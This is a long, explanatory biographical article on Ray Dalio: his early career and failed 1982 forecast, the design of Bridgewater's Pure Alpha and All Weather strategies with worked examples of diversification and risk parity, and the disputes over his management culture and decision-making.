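# Ray Dalio: from founding Bridgewater Associates to writing on the world order

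## Early career, the founding of Bridgewater and the failed forecast of 1982

Ray Dalio (born August 8, 1949) is an American investor and author who founded Bridgewater Associates in 1975 and built it into the world's largest hedge fund. Hedge funds are lightly regulated, pool money from institutions or wealthy people, and may borrow and bet on prices falling. Dalio gave up control of the firm in 2022 and now mainly writes and comments on debt, history and the rise and decline of great powers.

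### From Long Island to Shearson

Dalio lived in Queens, New York, until he was eight, when the family moved to Manhasset on Long Island. His father was a jazz musician. At 12 he began caddying at the Links Golf Club, where, according to Fortune (2026), he carried bags for Donald Stott, of a specialist Wall Street trading firm, and George Leib, a former chairman of the investment bank Blyth & Co. The golfers talked about stocks, and he put his caddying money into one. As Dalio recounts in *Principles* (2017), part autobiography and part management handbook, he chose Northeast Airlines because it was the only company he had heard of whose shares cost less than $5. The airline was close to bankruptcy, another company took it over, and he tripled his money, which he now puts down to luck. (Delta bought Northeast only in 1972, so he either held the shares for a decade or has an earlier change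 of owner in mind.)

Dalio entered C.W. Post College, also on Long Island, on probation because of his C average in high school. He majored in finance and finished with nearly perfect grades. A classmate, an older Vietnam veteran, introduced him to commodity futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and the trader puts down only a small deposit, called margin. Futures appealed to a student with little money because they offered leverage, the use of borrowed money or its equivalent to invest, which enlarges both gains and losses. With a margin of 5 percent, for example, $1,000 controls $20,000 worth of corn, so a 5 percent rise in the price of corn doubles the trader's money and a 5 percent fall wipes it out.

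He graduated in 1971 and spent that summer as a clerk on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. On Sunday, August 15, President Nixon announced on television that the United States would no longer keep its promise to exchange foreign central banks' dollars for gold. Dalio reasoned that paper money got its value from being a claim on gold. He therefore expected stocks to plunge on Monday morning, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose almost 4 percent.

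Four decades later, Bridgewater's *The All Weather Story* (2012) offered an explanation for the rise in stocks after Nixon's 1971 speech. In the firm's interpretation, prices already reflect what investors expect, so they move when conditions turn out differently. When a country has too much debt and its lenders will lend no more, it prints money to relieve the squeeze. This lowers the value of each dollar and loosens credit, both of which raise the dollar price of stocks and gold. The speech also included a 90-day freeze on wages and prices, tax cuts and a surcharge on imports, which may have contributed to the rise.

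Dalio spent the rest of the summer reading about past devaluations. He told The Hedge Fund Journal that the closest match to what had shocked him was March 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt cut Americans off from gold and stocks also rose. He concluded that one lifetime is too short a sample to trust, and that an investor has to study what happened in other times and countries.

He went on to Harvard Business School, spent a summer in the commodities department of the broker Merrill Lynch, then an unfashionable field, and received his MBA in 1973. *Principles* places the first oil shock in his second year at Harvard, but it began in October 1973, after he had left. The brokerage Dominick & Dominick hired him as director of commodities at $25,000 a year, but the falling stock market soon forced the firm to close its retail business. He moved to the firm that became Shearson, run by Sandy Weill,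 who later built Citigroup. There he helped cattle producers and grain dealers with hedging, which means taking a position whose gains would offset a possible loss elsewhere.

Shearson fired Dalio after little more than a year, following what The Hedge Fund Journal calls "a disagreement with his boss". Dalio says he had hired a stripper to undress during his lecture to a convention of California grain dealers, and had punched his boss in the face.

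### An advisory business in an apartment

Several of the brokers and clients would still pay for his advice, so in 1975 Dalio started Bridgewater Associates in his two-bedroom apartment in Manhattan. His office was the bedroom a flatmate had moved out of, and his staff were a friend from rugby and an assistant. He took the name from a dormant venture he had set up with a Harvard friend to try to sell American commodities abroad, "bridging the waters".

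Accounts differ on how much help Dalio had in founding Bridgewater. In *Principles* he credits the clients who followed him and does not mention Leib, the banker for whom he had caddied. The Hedge Fund Journal adds "some support" from Leib, whom it describes as a family friend. The finance site Today in the Markets gives the Leibs a much larger part. It reports that Leib's wife paid the young caddie to befriend her grandson, that Leib got him the clerkship at the stock exchange, and that Leib's friends helped to fund Bridgewater. The evidence for these details is thin, but Dalio probably had help from more than his clients.

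In these years Bridgewater managed risks for companies and was little like a hedge fund. Dalio advised clients on their exposure to prices and sometimes traded for them, for a fixed monthly fee or a share of the profits. He also traded his own money. The firm's daily market commentary, *Bridgewater Daily Observations*, became a paid product and the best known of its products. Bridgewater's history describes the commentary as part of the original business, but Dalio dates his first commentaries, which he sent to clients by telex, to the late 1970s, and the earliest issue Bridgewater has found is dated January 15, 1978.

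Dalio treated each market as a machine. For livestock, he estimated how many animals farmers were feeding, how fast the animals gained weight and when they would reach the butcher. For grain, he used acreage and rainfall to predict the harvest. He measured demand by the amount of money buyers spend, whereas textbooks use the quantity they buy. The price is then total spending divided by the quantity sold. If shoppers spend $100 million on beef and 50 million pounds are sold, the average price is $2 a pound. To forecast a price, he asked who the buyers and sellers were and what would change total spending and the quantity sold.

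The best-known product of this thinking is the hedge behind the Chicken McNugget. McDonald's, a client, wanted to launch the product but feared that rising chicken prices would reduce its margin. There was no usable futures market in chicken, and producers would not promise a fixed price because their own costs might jump. Dalio explained to another client, Lane Processing, then the country's largest chicken producer, that the cost of a chicken was the cost of the chick plus its feed. Chicks were cheap, and the volatile costs were corn and soymeal, which could both be hedged with futures.

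Suppose, with invented prices, that a pound of chicken costs 35 cents in corn and soymeal and 10 cents in everything else to produce. The producer offers McDonald's a fixed price of 50 cents a pound for delivery in six months and, on the same day, buys futures on the corn and soymeal it will need.

| Cents per pound of chicken | Feed price unchanged | Feed up 40% | Feed down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
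| Corn and soymeal at the market price | 35 | 49 | 28 |
| Chick, labor and other costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Futures: gain (−) or loss (+) | 0 | −14 | +7 |
| Net cost | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Profit at the fixed price of 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit without the futures | 5 | −9 | 12 |

The producer earns 5 cents whatever the price of feed. It gives up the windfall in the last column to avoid the loss in the middle one, so it can quote a fixed price. The hedge is sound, though some risk remains because the local price of feed can diverge from the futures price and the birds can eat more than planned. McDonald's introduced the McNugget in 1983. The story of the hedge comes from Dalio and his firm, and neither quotes McDonald's on how much it influenced that decision.

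### The forecast of 1982

By the late 1970s Dalio was also betting on interest rates, currencies and metals. He sold his silver at around $10 an ounce in late 1979, watched it climb to nearly $50, and then saw it crash below $11 in March 1980. From this he concluded that he tended to be right but early, a dangerous belief for a trader because any loss can then seem like a reason to wait.

In March 1981 Dalio told clients that a depression was coming, as bad as that of the 1930s or worse. He reasoned that debts had been growing faster than the incomes needed to service them, and that American banks had lent about 250 percent of their capital to developing countries, more than those countries could repay. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was also keeping money very tight to break inflation. He held gold in case the Fed gave in and printed money, and bonds in case it did not. When the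 positions lost money at first, he assumed he was early again, and by the autumn the bonds were making money.

In August 1982 Mexico defaulted on its debt. Dalio had predicted the default, and he became briefly famous. Congress invited him to testify. The Federal Reserve, however, was already lowering interest rates and supplying banks with more money to make credit cheaper, and it did more of both after the default. Stocks jumped. Dalio took the rise for a knee-jerk reaction, like the 15 percent rally before the crash of 1929.

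Dalio's testimony to the Joint Economic Committee on October 20, 1982, is a better source for his views at the time than his memory. It is printed in *The Unemployment Crisis and Policies for Economic Recovery* (1983), with a Bridgewater report from the same month. He told the committee that in a recession, companies run down their stocks of goods and borrow less, interest rates fall, and cash builds up again. In a depression, he said, they have to borrow more even as business shrinks, so rates stay high and cash drains away until lenders become frightened. After that, easing no longer works. He called this stage "failure" and said that the economy was "teetering on the brink" of it.

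Dalio argued that the Fed could prevent failure only by letting the money supply grow at more than twice its target rate, which would bring inflation of 15 to 18 percent by 1984. He called this hyperinflation, though economists usually reserve that word for much higher rates. In the report, he gave the economy about a 50 percent chance of responding to easing and, if it did, the Fed about a 50 percent chance of letting the expansion continue. Together, these estimates imply a 25 percent chance of very high inflation and a 75 percent chance of failure.

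Those numbers add up to 100, so Dalio gave no chance to a recovery with falling inflation, which he called "impossible" in his testimony. Such a recovery followed, and stocks had already hit bottom in August, two months before he spoke.

The record differs from his later account in several ways. *Principles* gives the odds in an October memo as 75 percent for failure, 20 percent for a brief success that ends in failure, and 5 percent for hyperinflation, his only inflationary scenario, which the record puts at 25 percent. He may have a different memo in mind, but neither version allowed for what happened. Foreign loans are central to his account now, but he did not mention them in his opening statement. He based his case there on American companies being short of cash, and the debtor countries come up only in the attached report.

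Dalio also sounds less certain in the record from the time than in his own recollection. *Principles* quotes him on the television program *Wall $treet Week* that November: "I can say that with absolute certainty, because I know how markets work." In the clip he plays in his TED talk *How to Build a Company Where the Best Ideas Win*, he is certain only that the economy cannot return to stagflation, a mix of weak growth and high inflation. He told Congress that he was "by no means certain" whether failure or inflation would come. He was confident that it would be one or the other, and he was wrong.

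Dalio's mistake was partly unusual. Francis Bator, a Harvard economist who testified just before him, also thought a rapid recovery with slowing inflation was unlikely unless the government restrained wages. But Bator called such a recovery a low-probability bet, while Dalio called it impossible, and Bator put the risk of another slump at only one in four. According to the October report, prominent forecasters, including Allen Sinai, who testified the same day, had expected growth of around 3.5 percent for 1982. Dalio had foreseen the slump they missed, but not how the economy would recover from it.

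His later explanation is that money fled the debtor countries for the United States and drove up the dollar. A strong dollar makes imports cheaper, so the Fed could cut rates without reviving inflation. Emergency loans from the Fed, and new credit that the International Monetary Fund helped arrange for the debtors, kept the banks from failing. He knew much of this at the time. The October report describes the "flight money" arriving from abroad and credits the strong dollar with holding prices down. It also notes that bad news was lifting stocks because it frightened the Fed into easing, much as in 1971. But he expected the dollar to weaken as soon as the economy revived.

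That autumn he held gold and a trade that would profit if banks came under more strain relative to the US Treasury. Both positions could make money only in the outcomes he had allowed for. He lost money for himself and his clients, though neither *Principles* nor the TED talk says how much. Bridgewater had moved in 1981 to Wilton, Connecticut, where it worked out of a barn. Dalio now let the staff go one by one. The last to leave was Paul Colman, a friend from the cattle trade who had brought his family from Oklahoma to join him. Dalio was the only employee left, and he borrowed $4,000 from his father to pay household bills.

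Dalio has told this story many times since. *Ray Dalio was so broke early in his career* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a 2025 conversation in which he drew two lessons from it. One was humility. He began to ask how he knew he was right and to look for the smartest people who disagreed with him. This is sensible, but it might not have saved him in 1982, because by his own account he had asked others to find the flaw in his depression argument and nobody could. The other lesson was diversification, spreading money across bets that do not rise and fall together. This addresses his 1982 problem more directly, since it limits the damage from a forecast that is wrong for reasons no one has thought of.

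## How Pure Alpha and All Weather were built, and Bridgewater's growth to 2011

### Trading rules and the World Bank's account

Diversification helps only investors who have several good bets to spread their money across. Dalio's bets came from a habit he formed in his early years as a consultant. According to *Inside the world's biggest hedge fund* (O'Keefe, 2009), he collected "decision rules" for his own trades, first in notebooks and later on computers. Each rule ties a cause to a trade. A simple hypothetical rule would be buying a country's bonds when its growth slows and its inflation falls.

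Once a rule is in a computer, the firm can back-test it by applying it to old prices to see what it would have earned. Bridgewater's *Our Founder* describes simulations covering all the major countries' markets over at least 100 years, or for as long as those markets have existed. The long span was meant to include events like those of 1971 and 1982, which had historical precedents but were new to Dalio. He also wanted people to work out each rule from cause and effect before the computer applied it. According to CERF's *Ray Dalio's Principles*, a review of his book, he trusts such rules more than patterns that a computer finds by searching the data, because he thinks the rules are more likely to keep working.

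The firm also set a limit on losses. The Hedge Fund Journal reports that Dalio did not want losses to exceed a third from a previous peak. Recovering from a loss of a third takes a gain of 50 percent, but recovering from a loss of half takes 100 percent, and from a loss of three quarters, 300 percent.

After 1982 Bridgewater rebuilt itself by managing companies' debts and currency exposures, eventually $700 million of them. For each company it worked out the position that would leave the least risk, hedged to reach it, and then traded around it for a share of the profit. The World Bank's pension fund, which had been reading the firm's research, gave it $5 million to invest in bonds. This happened in 1987 according to Bridgewater's account of All Weather, but in 1985 according to the firm's biography of Dalio and McDaniel (2011), *Is Ray Dalio the Steve Jobs of Investing?* Hilda Ochoa, who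 ran the pension fund, told McDaniel that most economic analysis went back and forth without a conclusion, while Dalio turned his into "actual action points".

Bridgewater treated the bond account like a company's debts. The client's bond index was the neutral position, and the firm counted separately whatever it made or lost by departing from it. It came to describe every investment in this way:

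return = cash + beta + alpha

The cash return is what the money would earn at almost no risk. Beta is the extra return from holding a market, and alpha is what the manager adds or loses by departing from that market. If cash pays 2 percent and the stock market returns 7 percent, the beta is 5 percent. A stock manager who returns 8 percent has added 1 percent of alpha, and the client should not pay high fees for the other 7 percent.

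Pension funds usually bought the parts together. They decided how much to put in each market and then hired managers for each, so a fund with most of its money in American stocks also got most of its alpha from people picking American stocks. Dalio objected in a 2004 paper for the magazine Investment & Pensions Europe that American stocks are among the hardest markets to beat, and that alpha need not come from the same market as beta. A fund can get its stock market return cheaply through futures and hire the best active manager it can find in any market. Bridgewater sold this as an "alpha overlay". The client chose a benchmark, and the firm replicated it and added its own bets at a level of risk the client set. By 2004 it was doing this for 26 benchmarks.

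Separating the parts also shows how hard alpha is to get. Markets tend to beat cash over long periods because investors want payment for taking risk. Alpha is zero-sum, since one manager's gain is another's loss, and the average is slightly negative after fees and trading costs. Dalio made this point in the paper and added that more alpha would mean lower returns for about half of investors.

### Pure Alpha and the arithmetic of diversification

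Pure Alpha, which Bridgewater launched in 1991, consists only of the active bets. (O'Keefe says it started in 1990, with money from Loews and Kodak.) It can bet on rises or falls in bonds, currencies, stock indexes and commodities, and its return should depend little on whether stocks go up.

Its design relies on two measures, volatility and correlation. Volatility is how widely a return varies around its average, and investors commonly use it to measure risk. With a volatility of 15 percent, the return will be within 15 percentage points of the average in about two years out of three. Correlation measures how closely two returns move together, from 1 (in step) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly opposite).

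In *Principles*, Dalio recalls asking Brian Gold, a young mathematics graduate at the firm, to chart how a portfolio's risk falls as one adds bets with different correlations (passage reprinted in Macro Ops' *Ray Dalio on The Holy Grail Portfolio*, 2020). The chart showed that with 15 to 20 good, uncorrelated bets, he could cut risk dramatically without lowering his expected return. He called this the "Holy Grail of Investing". In O'Keefe's profile, he said that 15 or more such bets would cut risk by 80 percent.

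The claim is easy to check. Suppose a portfolio holds *n* bets of equal size, each with risk *s*, and the average correlation between them is *r*. Then:

portfolio risk = *s* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

The first term under the root is the risk specific to each bet, which shrinks as bets are added because some win while others lose. The second is the risk the bets share, which remains however many are added. The table shows how much risk falls compared with a single bet.

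| Number of bets | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 47% | 18% |
| 15 | 74% | 60% | 21% |
| 25 | 80% | 63% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 68% | 23% |

Fifteen uncorrelated bets therefore cut risk by 74 percent, so the 80 percent figure is slightly exaggerated. A cut that large takes 25 bets. The correlation matters far more, because at an average of only 0.1, no number of bets cuts risk by more than 68 percent. Dalio made the same point about stock pickers, writing that a thousand stocks with a correlation of 0.6 diversify a portfolio little better than five. The last column confirms this.

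The bets also have to make money on average, because diversification reduces risk but doesn't create returns. In an example in Dalio's 2004 paper, each source of alpha earns 0.35 percent for every 1 percent of risk. According to The Hedge Fund Journal, Bridgewater aimed for a ratio of return to risk of about one for the whole portfolio. Nine bets like those in the example would reach that ratio if they were uncorrelated, but at a correlation of 0.1 it would take 40. This helps explain why the firm bet on so many markets. By 2009 its computers were searching roughly 100 categories for opportunities, from the price of industrial metals to the gap between two emerging countries' interest rates.

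To build the system, Dalio and his colleagues Bob Prince and Dan Bernstein picked their best rules from about a thousand and back-tested them together. Dalio called it the "killer system", because it would either make a fortune or, if he had missed something, kill the firm. In the back-test, the combination earned three to five times as much per unit of risk as the firm's earlier approach. An improvement that large would take between 9 and 25 uncorrelated bets, so the result is plausible, but choosing the best of a thousand rules makes any back-test look better than it should. If every rule were worthless and each had a 1 in 40 chance of looking good by luck, about 25 would still look good. Dalio insisted on a causal reason and on evidence from several countries, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. His 2004 paper, written after years of real trading, gives a lower figure of two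 to four times for the improvement from this kind of diversification.

Dalio acknowledges that the economist Harry Markowitz had worked out the mathematics behind the idea decades earlier. Ochoa told McDaniel that neither Pure Alpha nor All Weather was Dalio's true innovation, and credited him instead for the breadth and depth of his work with economic data. That seems fair, since the formula was available to anyone but few could find dozens of largely unrelated bets to use in it.

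O'Keefe reports that Pure Alpha's early returns averaged 15 percent a year before fees over 18 years, and that the fund never lost more than 2 percent in a year. Bridgewater charged 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits. If those terms applied throughout, clients kept a little over 10 percent a year. Leverage was about 4 to 1, which O'Keefe considered low for this kind of fund. A second version, Pure Alpha II, made the same bets with 50 percent more risk.

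### All Weather and the four conditions

All Weather is a portfolio for an investor who has no view of the future. Dalio started it in 1996 for his family's trust. Alpha depends on talented people, and he could not be sure who would choose them after his death, so he wanted a portfolio made entirely of beta.

Around 1990 Rusty Olson, a client who ran a large manufacturer's pension fund, asked what Bridgewater thought of his plan to protect the fund's stocks with long-term government bonds. The firm replied that bonds do best in a recession with falling inflation and stocks do best when the economy grows, so each could offset the other. Ordinary bonds move too little to balance stocks, but futures could raise the bonds' risk to the same level. A few years later Prince tested portfolios in an early version of Excel and found that those balanced against surprises in inflation did best. Dalio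 replied that the portfolio should also be balanced against surprises in growth, and drew a diagram with four boxes.

| | Above expectations | Below expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Stocks, commodities, corporate bonds | Government bonds, inflation-linked bonds |
| Inflation | Commodities, inflation-linked bonds | Stocks, government bonds |

As in 1971, prices move when events differ from what investors expected. Growth of 2 percent is good for stocks if investors feared a recession and bad if they hoped for 4 percent. All Weather puts a quarter of its risk in each box, so that a surprise that hurts one group of assets should help another. The effects of the surprises roughly cancel out, leaving the return that all these assets should earn above cash over time.

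Dividing a portfolio by risk in this way later became known as risk parity. An example shows how it differs from the usual advice to hold 60 percent stocks and 40 percent bonds. Suppose stocks have a risk of 15 percent and bonds 5 percent, the two are uncorrelated, and both earn 0.3 percent above cash for each 1 percent of risk. Stocks then earn 4.5 percent above cash, and bonds earn 1.5 percent above cash.

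In the 60/40 portfolio, stocks contribute 60 percent of 15, or 9 points of risk, and bonds contribute 40 percent of 5, or 2 points. Independent risks combine by adding their squares (variances), so stocks account for 81 parts out of 85, or 95 percent of the total. To balance the two, the investor puts 25 percent in stocks and 75 percent in bonds, which gives each 3.75 points. This mix is safe but earns little, so the investor borrows an amount equal to the original investment and doubles both holdings.

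| | Stocks only | 60/40 | 25/75 | 25/75, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return above cash | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.25% | 4.5% |
| Risk, correlation 0 | 15% | 9.2% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Risk, correlation 0.6 | 15% | 10.3% | 6.7% | 13.4% |

The doubled mix earns as much as stocks with about 30 percent less risk. Bridgewater's *The Biggest Mistake in Investing*, a 2004 client note, estimated that ignoring this cost a typical investor about 3 percent a year, and called the improvement a "free lunch".

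Borrowing to hold more of a low-volatility asset can be safer than owning a volatile one outright. Dalio also points out that most companies borrow, so their shareholders already have leverage without noticing it. But a shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares, whereas a fund that has borrowed may have to find cash or sell assets after prices fall.

Economists might object that if risk parity had an advantage, investors would already have competed it away. In the standard theory of asset prices, everyone can borrow freely, and prices adjust until the best mix is the whole market, with each asset held in proportion to its market value. Bridgewater replied that many investors cannot or will not borrow. They buy stocks to reach their return targets instead, which leaves safer assets cheap for those who do borrow. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the advantage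 should shrink as risk parity becomes popular.

The weakest points are the assumptions about correlation and bonds. At a correlation of 0.6, most of the benefit in the example disappears. The arrangement also depends on the assets beating cash, since the investor borrows cash. Dalio named this risk in 2004 and wrote that he was "very comfortable" with it, partly because his simulations included the very tight money of 1980–81. However, they ran from 1970, and for most of that time interest rates were falling from their peak in the early 1980s, which is about the best set of conditions for bonds. The firm's 1990 memo to Olson had also warned that cash does best when money is tight, a condition that none of the boxes covers.

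### From the 2008 crisis to the exchange-traded fund

In 2008, Pure Alpha gained 14 percent before fees, while the average hedge fund lost 18 percent. All Weather lost about 20 percent as investors sold almost everything to get cash. A 60/40 portfolio of American stocks and bonds lost roughly the same, so risk balancing gave no visible protection in the worst crisis since the 1930s.

In March 2009, Dalio told O'Keefe that stocks would very likely get "materially cheaper", but they had already hit bottom that month. He had made a similar mistake in 1982. Pure Alpha reportedly gained only 2 to 4 percent in 2009, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 19 percent. Because of diversification, his error this time only made clients miss a rally.

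All Weather's trouble that year is harder to reconcile with its design, because the portfolio was meant to work without forecasts. McDaniel reports that near the bottom of the market Bridgewater switched it to "depression mode" and cut its leverage. Acting on that forecast left All Weather more than 15 percent behind its benchmark by September, with a gain of about 7 percent. Bridgewater's 2012 history of All Weather calls the strategy passive and omits the episode. Dalio told The Hedge Fund Journal that the firm also cut back on bonds when interest rates reached zero, which was sensible but required judgment too.

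Pure Alpha and All Weather both recovered strongly. Bridgewater's most aggressive fund gained nearly 45 percent in 2010, according to the New York magazine article *Pursuing Self-Interest in Harmony With the Laws of the Universe*, as reproduced by the Cult Education Institute. The Economist, in a passage that The Reformed Broker quotes, put Pure Alpha's 2011 gains for investors at $13.8 billion.

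All Weather did better than Pure Alpha in 2012, but Fortune's *Why the world's biggest hedge fund missed big in 2012* (2013) warned that bonds were no longer the safe investment that risk parity relied on. The warning proved right in 2013, when American stocks rose nearly 30 percent, the main bond index fell just over 2 percent, and All Weather did worse than the bond index (Fortune, 2014). By then, All Weather held $70 billion.

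The hardest test came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly to fight inflation. Fortune (2023) reported that American stocks fell a little more than 18 percent and bonds 13 percent, the first year in which both had lost more than 10 percent. The doubled mix in the example above would have lost about 29 percent before the cost of borrowing, compared with 16 percent for a 60/40 portfolio. All Weather also holds commodities and inflation-linked bonds, so the example only illustrates what leverage does when stocks and bonds fall together. Fortune (2024) reported that many risk-parity funds became more volatile than intended, some more so than in 2008. Bridgewater acknowledged to Indiana's public pension system that All Weather had returned less than expected, but maintained that the approach was still better over a decade.

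Bloomberg's *Bridgewater Doubles China Assets, ‘Strongly Bullish’ on Bonds* (2023) reported that All Weather Plus No. 2, a Chinese version of All Weather, returned 7.4 percent before fees in 2022. China did not have America's inflation, and its central bank was easing. The main All Weather fund returned 10.6 percent in 2023, according to Financial Advisor.

In March 2025 Bridgewater and the asset manager State Street opened the strategy to ordinary investors through an exchange-traded fund with a fee of 0.85 percent a year. In late August 2026 the fund was up nearly 11 percent for the year. Then stocks and gold fell together and bonds failed to offset them, and by November 13 the gain was down to 3 percent. Caixin's *股金同跌 桥水全天候ETF创阶段新低* (2026) reported a six-month low of $27.94 on November 16. Stock Analysis' *State Street Bridgewater All Weather ETF (ALLW)* shows a close of $27.18 on November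 20, about 11 percent below the highest price of the previous 12 months. The loss is modest next to 2008, but like the larger ones, it happened because assets that were supposed to offset each other fell at once.

### From $5 billion to more than $100 billion

Bridgewater managed about $5 billion in the mid-1990s, $38 billion in 2003 and $50 billion in 2007. By March 2009 it managed about $80 billion, including $38.6 billion in Pure Alpha and $17.9 billion in All Weather. Total assets passed $100 billion in 2010 and were $125 billion in late 2011. From the mid-1990s to 2010, assets grew by a little over 20 percent a year. O'Keefe's figure of more than 40 percent a year for the decade to 2009 looks too high, because it would mean the firm had less than $3 billion in 1999.

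The crash in technology stocks after 2000 brought in much of the money. Pension funds that had relied on stocks now had too little to pay their future pensions, and Pure Alpha had done well while stocks fell. All Weather had attracted little interest outside the firm until then. Its first outside client was a corporate pension fund run by Britt Harris, who knew Prince because they coached their children together. Harris demanded a long investigation so that he would have something to show the regulators, and then invested $200 million. A car company then invested in a mix of about 70 percent All Weather and 30 percent Pure Alpha.

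By the end of 2005, Dalio thought Bridgewater was near the limit of how much money it could invest well, because large trades move prices against the buyer. The firm stopped taking new accounts and told clients with traditional bond portfolios to move to Pure Alpha or leave. Some left, and others gave the firm more money. The staff grew from just under 100 in 2000 to about 800 in 2009, when the firm served 270 institutions, about half of them outside the United States.

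Sources differ on when Bridgewater became the world's largest hedge fund firm. McDaniel suggests about 2005, O'Keefe called it the biggest in March 2009, and the magazine Institutional Investor put it first in its 2011 ranking. Some of the difference may come from what each source counted. All Weather makes no bets on falling prices and is hardly a hedge fund in the usual sense. Without it and the firm's other conventional accounts, Bridgewater would have been about half as large in early 2009.

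## Principles, weaker returns and the handover of Bridgewater

### From a staff document to a bestseller

As Bridgewater's staff grew toward 800, Dalio decided to write down how he wanted them to work. Every employee had to study the resulting 62-page document, which O'Keefe described in 2009. One passage tells them to value the truth so highly that "they are willing to humiliate themselves to get it". By late 2011 a version with more than 210 management rules was on the firm's website. Readers had downloaded it over 500,000 times within a year, according to McDaniel, and Dalio was turning publishers away. He later changed his mind, and *Principles* came out as a book in September 2017. "This is the best gift I could give the world," he told an interviewer, according to Air Mail. A Bloomberg report, copied into the forum thread *Ray Dalio Bridgewater Performance*, put sales at more than two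 million by December 2019.

The rules follow from the lesson Dalio drew from 1982, that he needed people to find the flaws in his thinking. He believes that ego keeps most people from admitting mistakes, so he set up routines to expose mistakes, an approach he calls radical transparency. The firm taped almost every meeting and let staff listen to the recordings. Managers could not evaluate an employee who was not present. When something went wrong, employees had to file a memo in an "Issues Log", and the firm then held "drill-down" sessions to find out why someone had failed. Juniors were supposed to argue with their bosses, who had to encourage it.

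Employees also rated one another. In his TED talk, Dalio shows an app in which people score their colleagues during a meeting, and a researcher gives him 3 out of 10 for balancing open-mindedness and assertiveness. Ratings went onto "baseball cards", profiles that scored each employee on many attributes, including believability. *Principles* defines people as believable on a subject if they have repeatedly succeeded at it and can explain how.

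Believability weighting uses these scores in decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people vote on whether to buy government bonds.

| Voter | Believability | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Senior strategist | 8 | Don't buy |
| Bond trader | 5 | Don't buy |
| Three new analysts | 2 each | Buy |
| Result with equal votes | | 3 to 2 for buying |
| Result with weighted votes | | 13 to 6 against buying |

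Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on how well the weights match ability. Suppose the strategist is right 80 percent of the time, the trader 70 percent and each analyst 55 percent, their mistakes are unrelated, and buying and not buying seemed equally likely to be right beforehand. The strategist's vote makes the odds 4 to 1 against buying, the trader's vote multiplies them by 2.3, and the analysts' three votes divide them by 1.8. The final odds are about 5 to 1, so the two seniors have an 84 percent chance of being right. But if all five are right 60 percent of the time, the three analysts have a 60 percent chance of being right, and the weighted vote gives the answer more likely to be wrong.

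Telling these cases apart takes a long record. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time needs about 100 forecasts before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and large economic questions come up only a few times a year. Colleagues' ratings can help make up for a short record, but they also partly reflect reputation. Dalio would probably have scored very well in October 1982, because Mexico had just defaulted, as he had predicted.

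### The case for the system and the case against

The system's supporters could point to Greg Jensen, who joined as an intern in 1996 and was head of research at 34. He told O'Keefe that the firm judged his contribution on logic and principle rather than on who held power. Bob Eichinger, a consultant on managing talent, thought that if five organizational psychologists designed a perfect company culture, they would produce something similar, though he also worked part-time for Bridgewater. The firm's retention was good too. In 2023, Bridgewater said that it had more than 1,200 employees, and that a third of them and nearly 70 percent of its clients had been with the firm for at least ten years.

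Staff loyalty is weaker evidence than it looks, because many who disliked the system left early. McDaniel put turnover at 25 percent within the first 18 months. He also describes a senior executive who once drove to work and could not get out of the car, dreading the 12 hours ahead. John Cassidy of The New Yorker spent a day at the firm and saw no junior employee challenge a senior one, but several employees told McDaniel that this happened. In 2016 The New York Times reported an employee's complaint that called the firm a "cauldron of fear". *Read the World Largest Hedge Fund’s Response to Claims of Harassment* (Shen, 2016) covered the letter in which Dalio disputed that portrayal.

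Jensen later provided better evidence against parts of the system. In *Ray Dalio is finally giving up control of Bridgewater Capital* (Schatzker, 2022), he said that the firm reviewed its methods after heavy losses in 2020 and found that several were holding back creativity and collaboration. He thought some of the tools meant to make people speak their minds had worked and others had not. The firm cut the baseball cards to a narrower, more practical set of ratings. Few people had done better under the system than Jensen, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults, though by then he had a new regime to promote.

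The harshest account is *The Fund* (2023) by Rob Copeland, a New York Times reporter. Fortune (2023) summarizes an early scene in which Dalio berates a pregnant executive on camera as she weeps, then sends the video to all employees and shows it to job candidates. *Ray Dalio slams 'tragedy' of a New York Times journalist's shocking book* (Daniel, 2023) recounts another scene, in which James Comey, the future FBI director, investigates an employee's failure to bring in bagels and holds mock trials over it. According to The Deep Dive, Copeland also claims that Dalio rigged his own believability score to stay on top, which would mean that his score reflected his rank. Axios' *Crying staff, strippers, filthy poems* (2023) interprets the book as an emphatic argument that the investment returns did not require any of this.

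### Who made the investment decisions

Copeland also disputes Bridgewater's account of how it invested. In *How Does the World's Largest Hedge Fund Really Make Its Money?* (2023), an excerpt from the book in The New York Times, he writes that fewer than 20 percent of about 2,000 employees worked on investments or research. He says only about ten people, the "Circle of Trust", knew how the firm traded, and they had signed lifetime contracts. By his account, the long Monday debates that clients came to watch had almost no effect on the trades.

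Copeland's sources say that Pure Alpha ran on if-then rules, many of which simply followed trends. One rule was to bet against a country's currency when its interest rates fell. Dalio, Jensen and Bob Prince all had to approve a new rule, but Jensen and Prince seldom opposed Dalio. Dalio could also order any trade he wanted, including a bet against the dollar that he kept up unsuccessfully for about a decade after 2008. Around the end of 2016, according to people who say they were present, colleagues showed Dalio a study in which his ideas had been wrong as often as right, and he crumpled it up and threw it away.

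Copeland drew on hundreds of interviews as well as emails, recordings, notes taken at the time and court records. The employees who describe the inner circle are anonymous in the excerpt, but Daniel notes that several senior executives speak on the record in the book. Lawyers for Dalio and Bridgewater replied that nobody had commissioned such a study and that no such meeting took place. They also denied that Dalio "called the shots", saying that "the system makes the decision 98 percent of the time".

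Dalio's reply, *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates*, calls Copeland a rejected job applicant who made up dialogue and relied on dismissed employees. Copeland had disclosed his job applications in the book. Dalio also said a fact-checker had found more than 400 invented points. Bridgewater called the book's overall narrative "ridiculous", and its chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, told employees the firm would not respond point by point (*CEO Nir Bar Dea's Statement to the Bridgewater Community*). Copeland told Daniel he stood by the book entirely. At the time, neither Dalio nor the firm had said they would sue.

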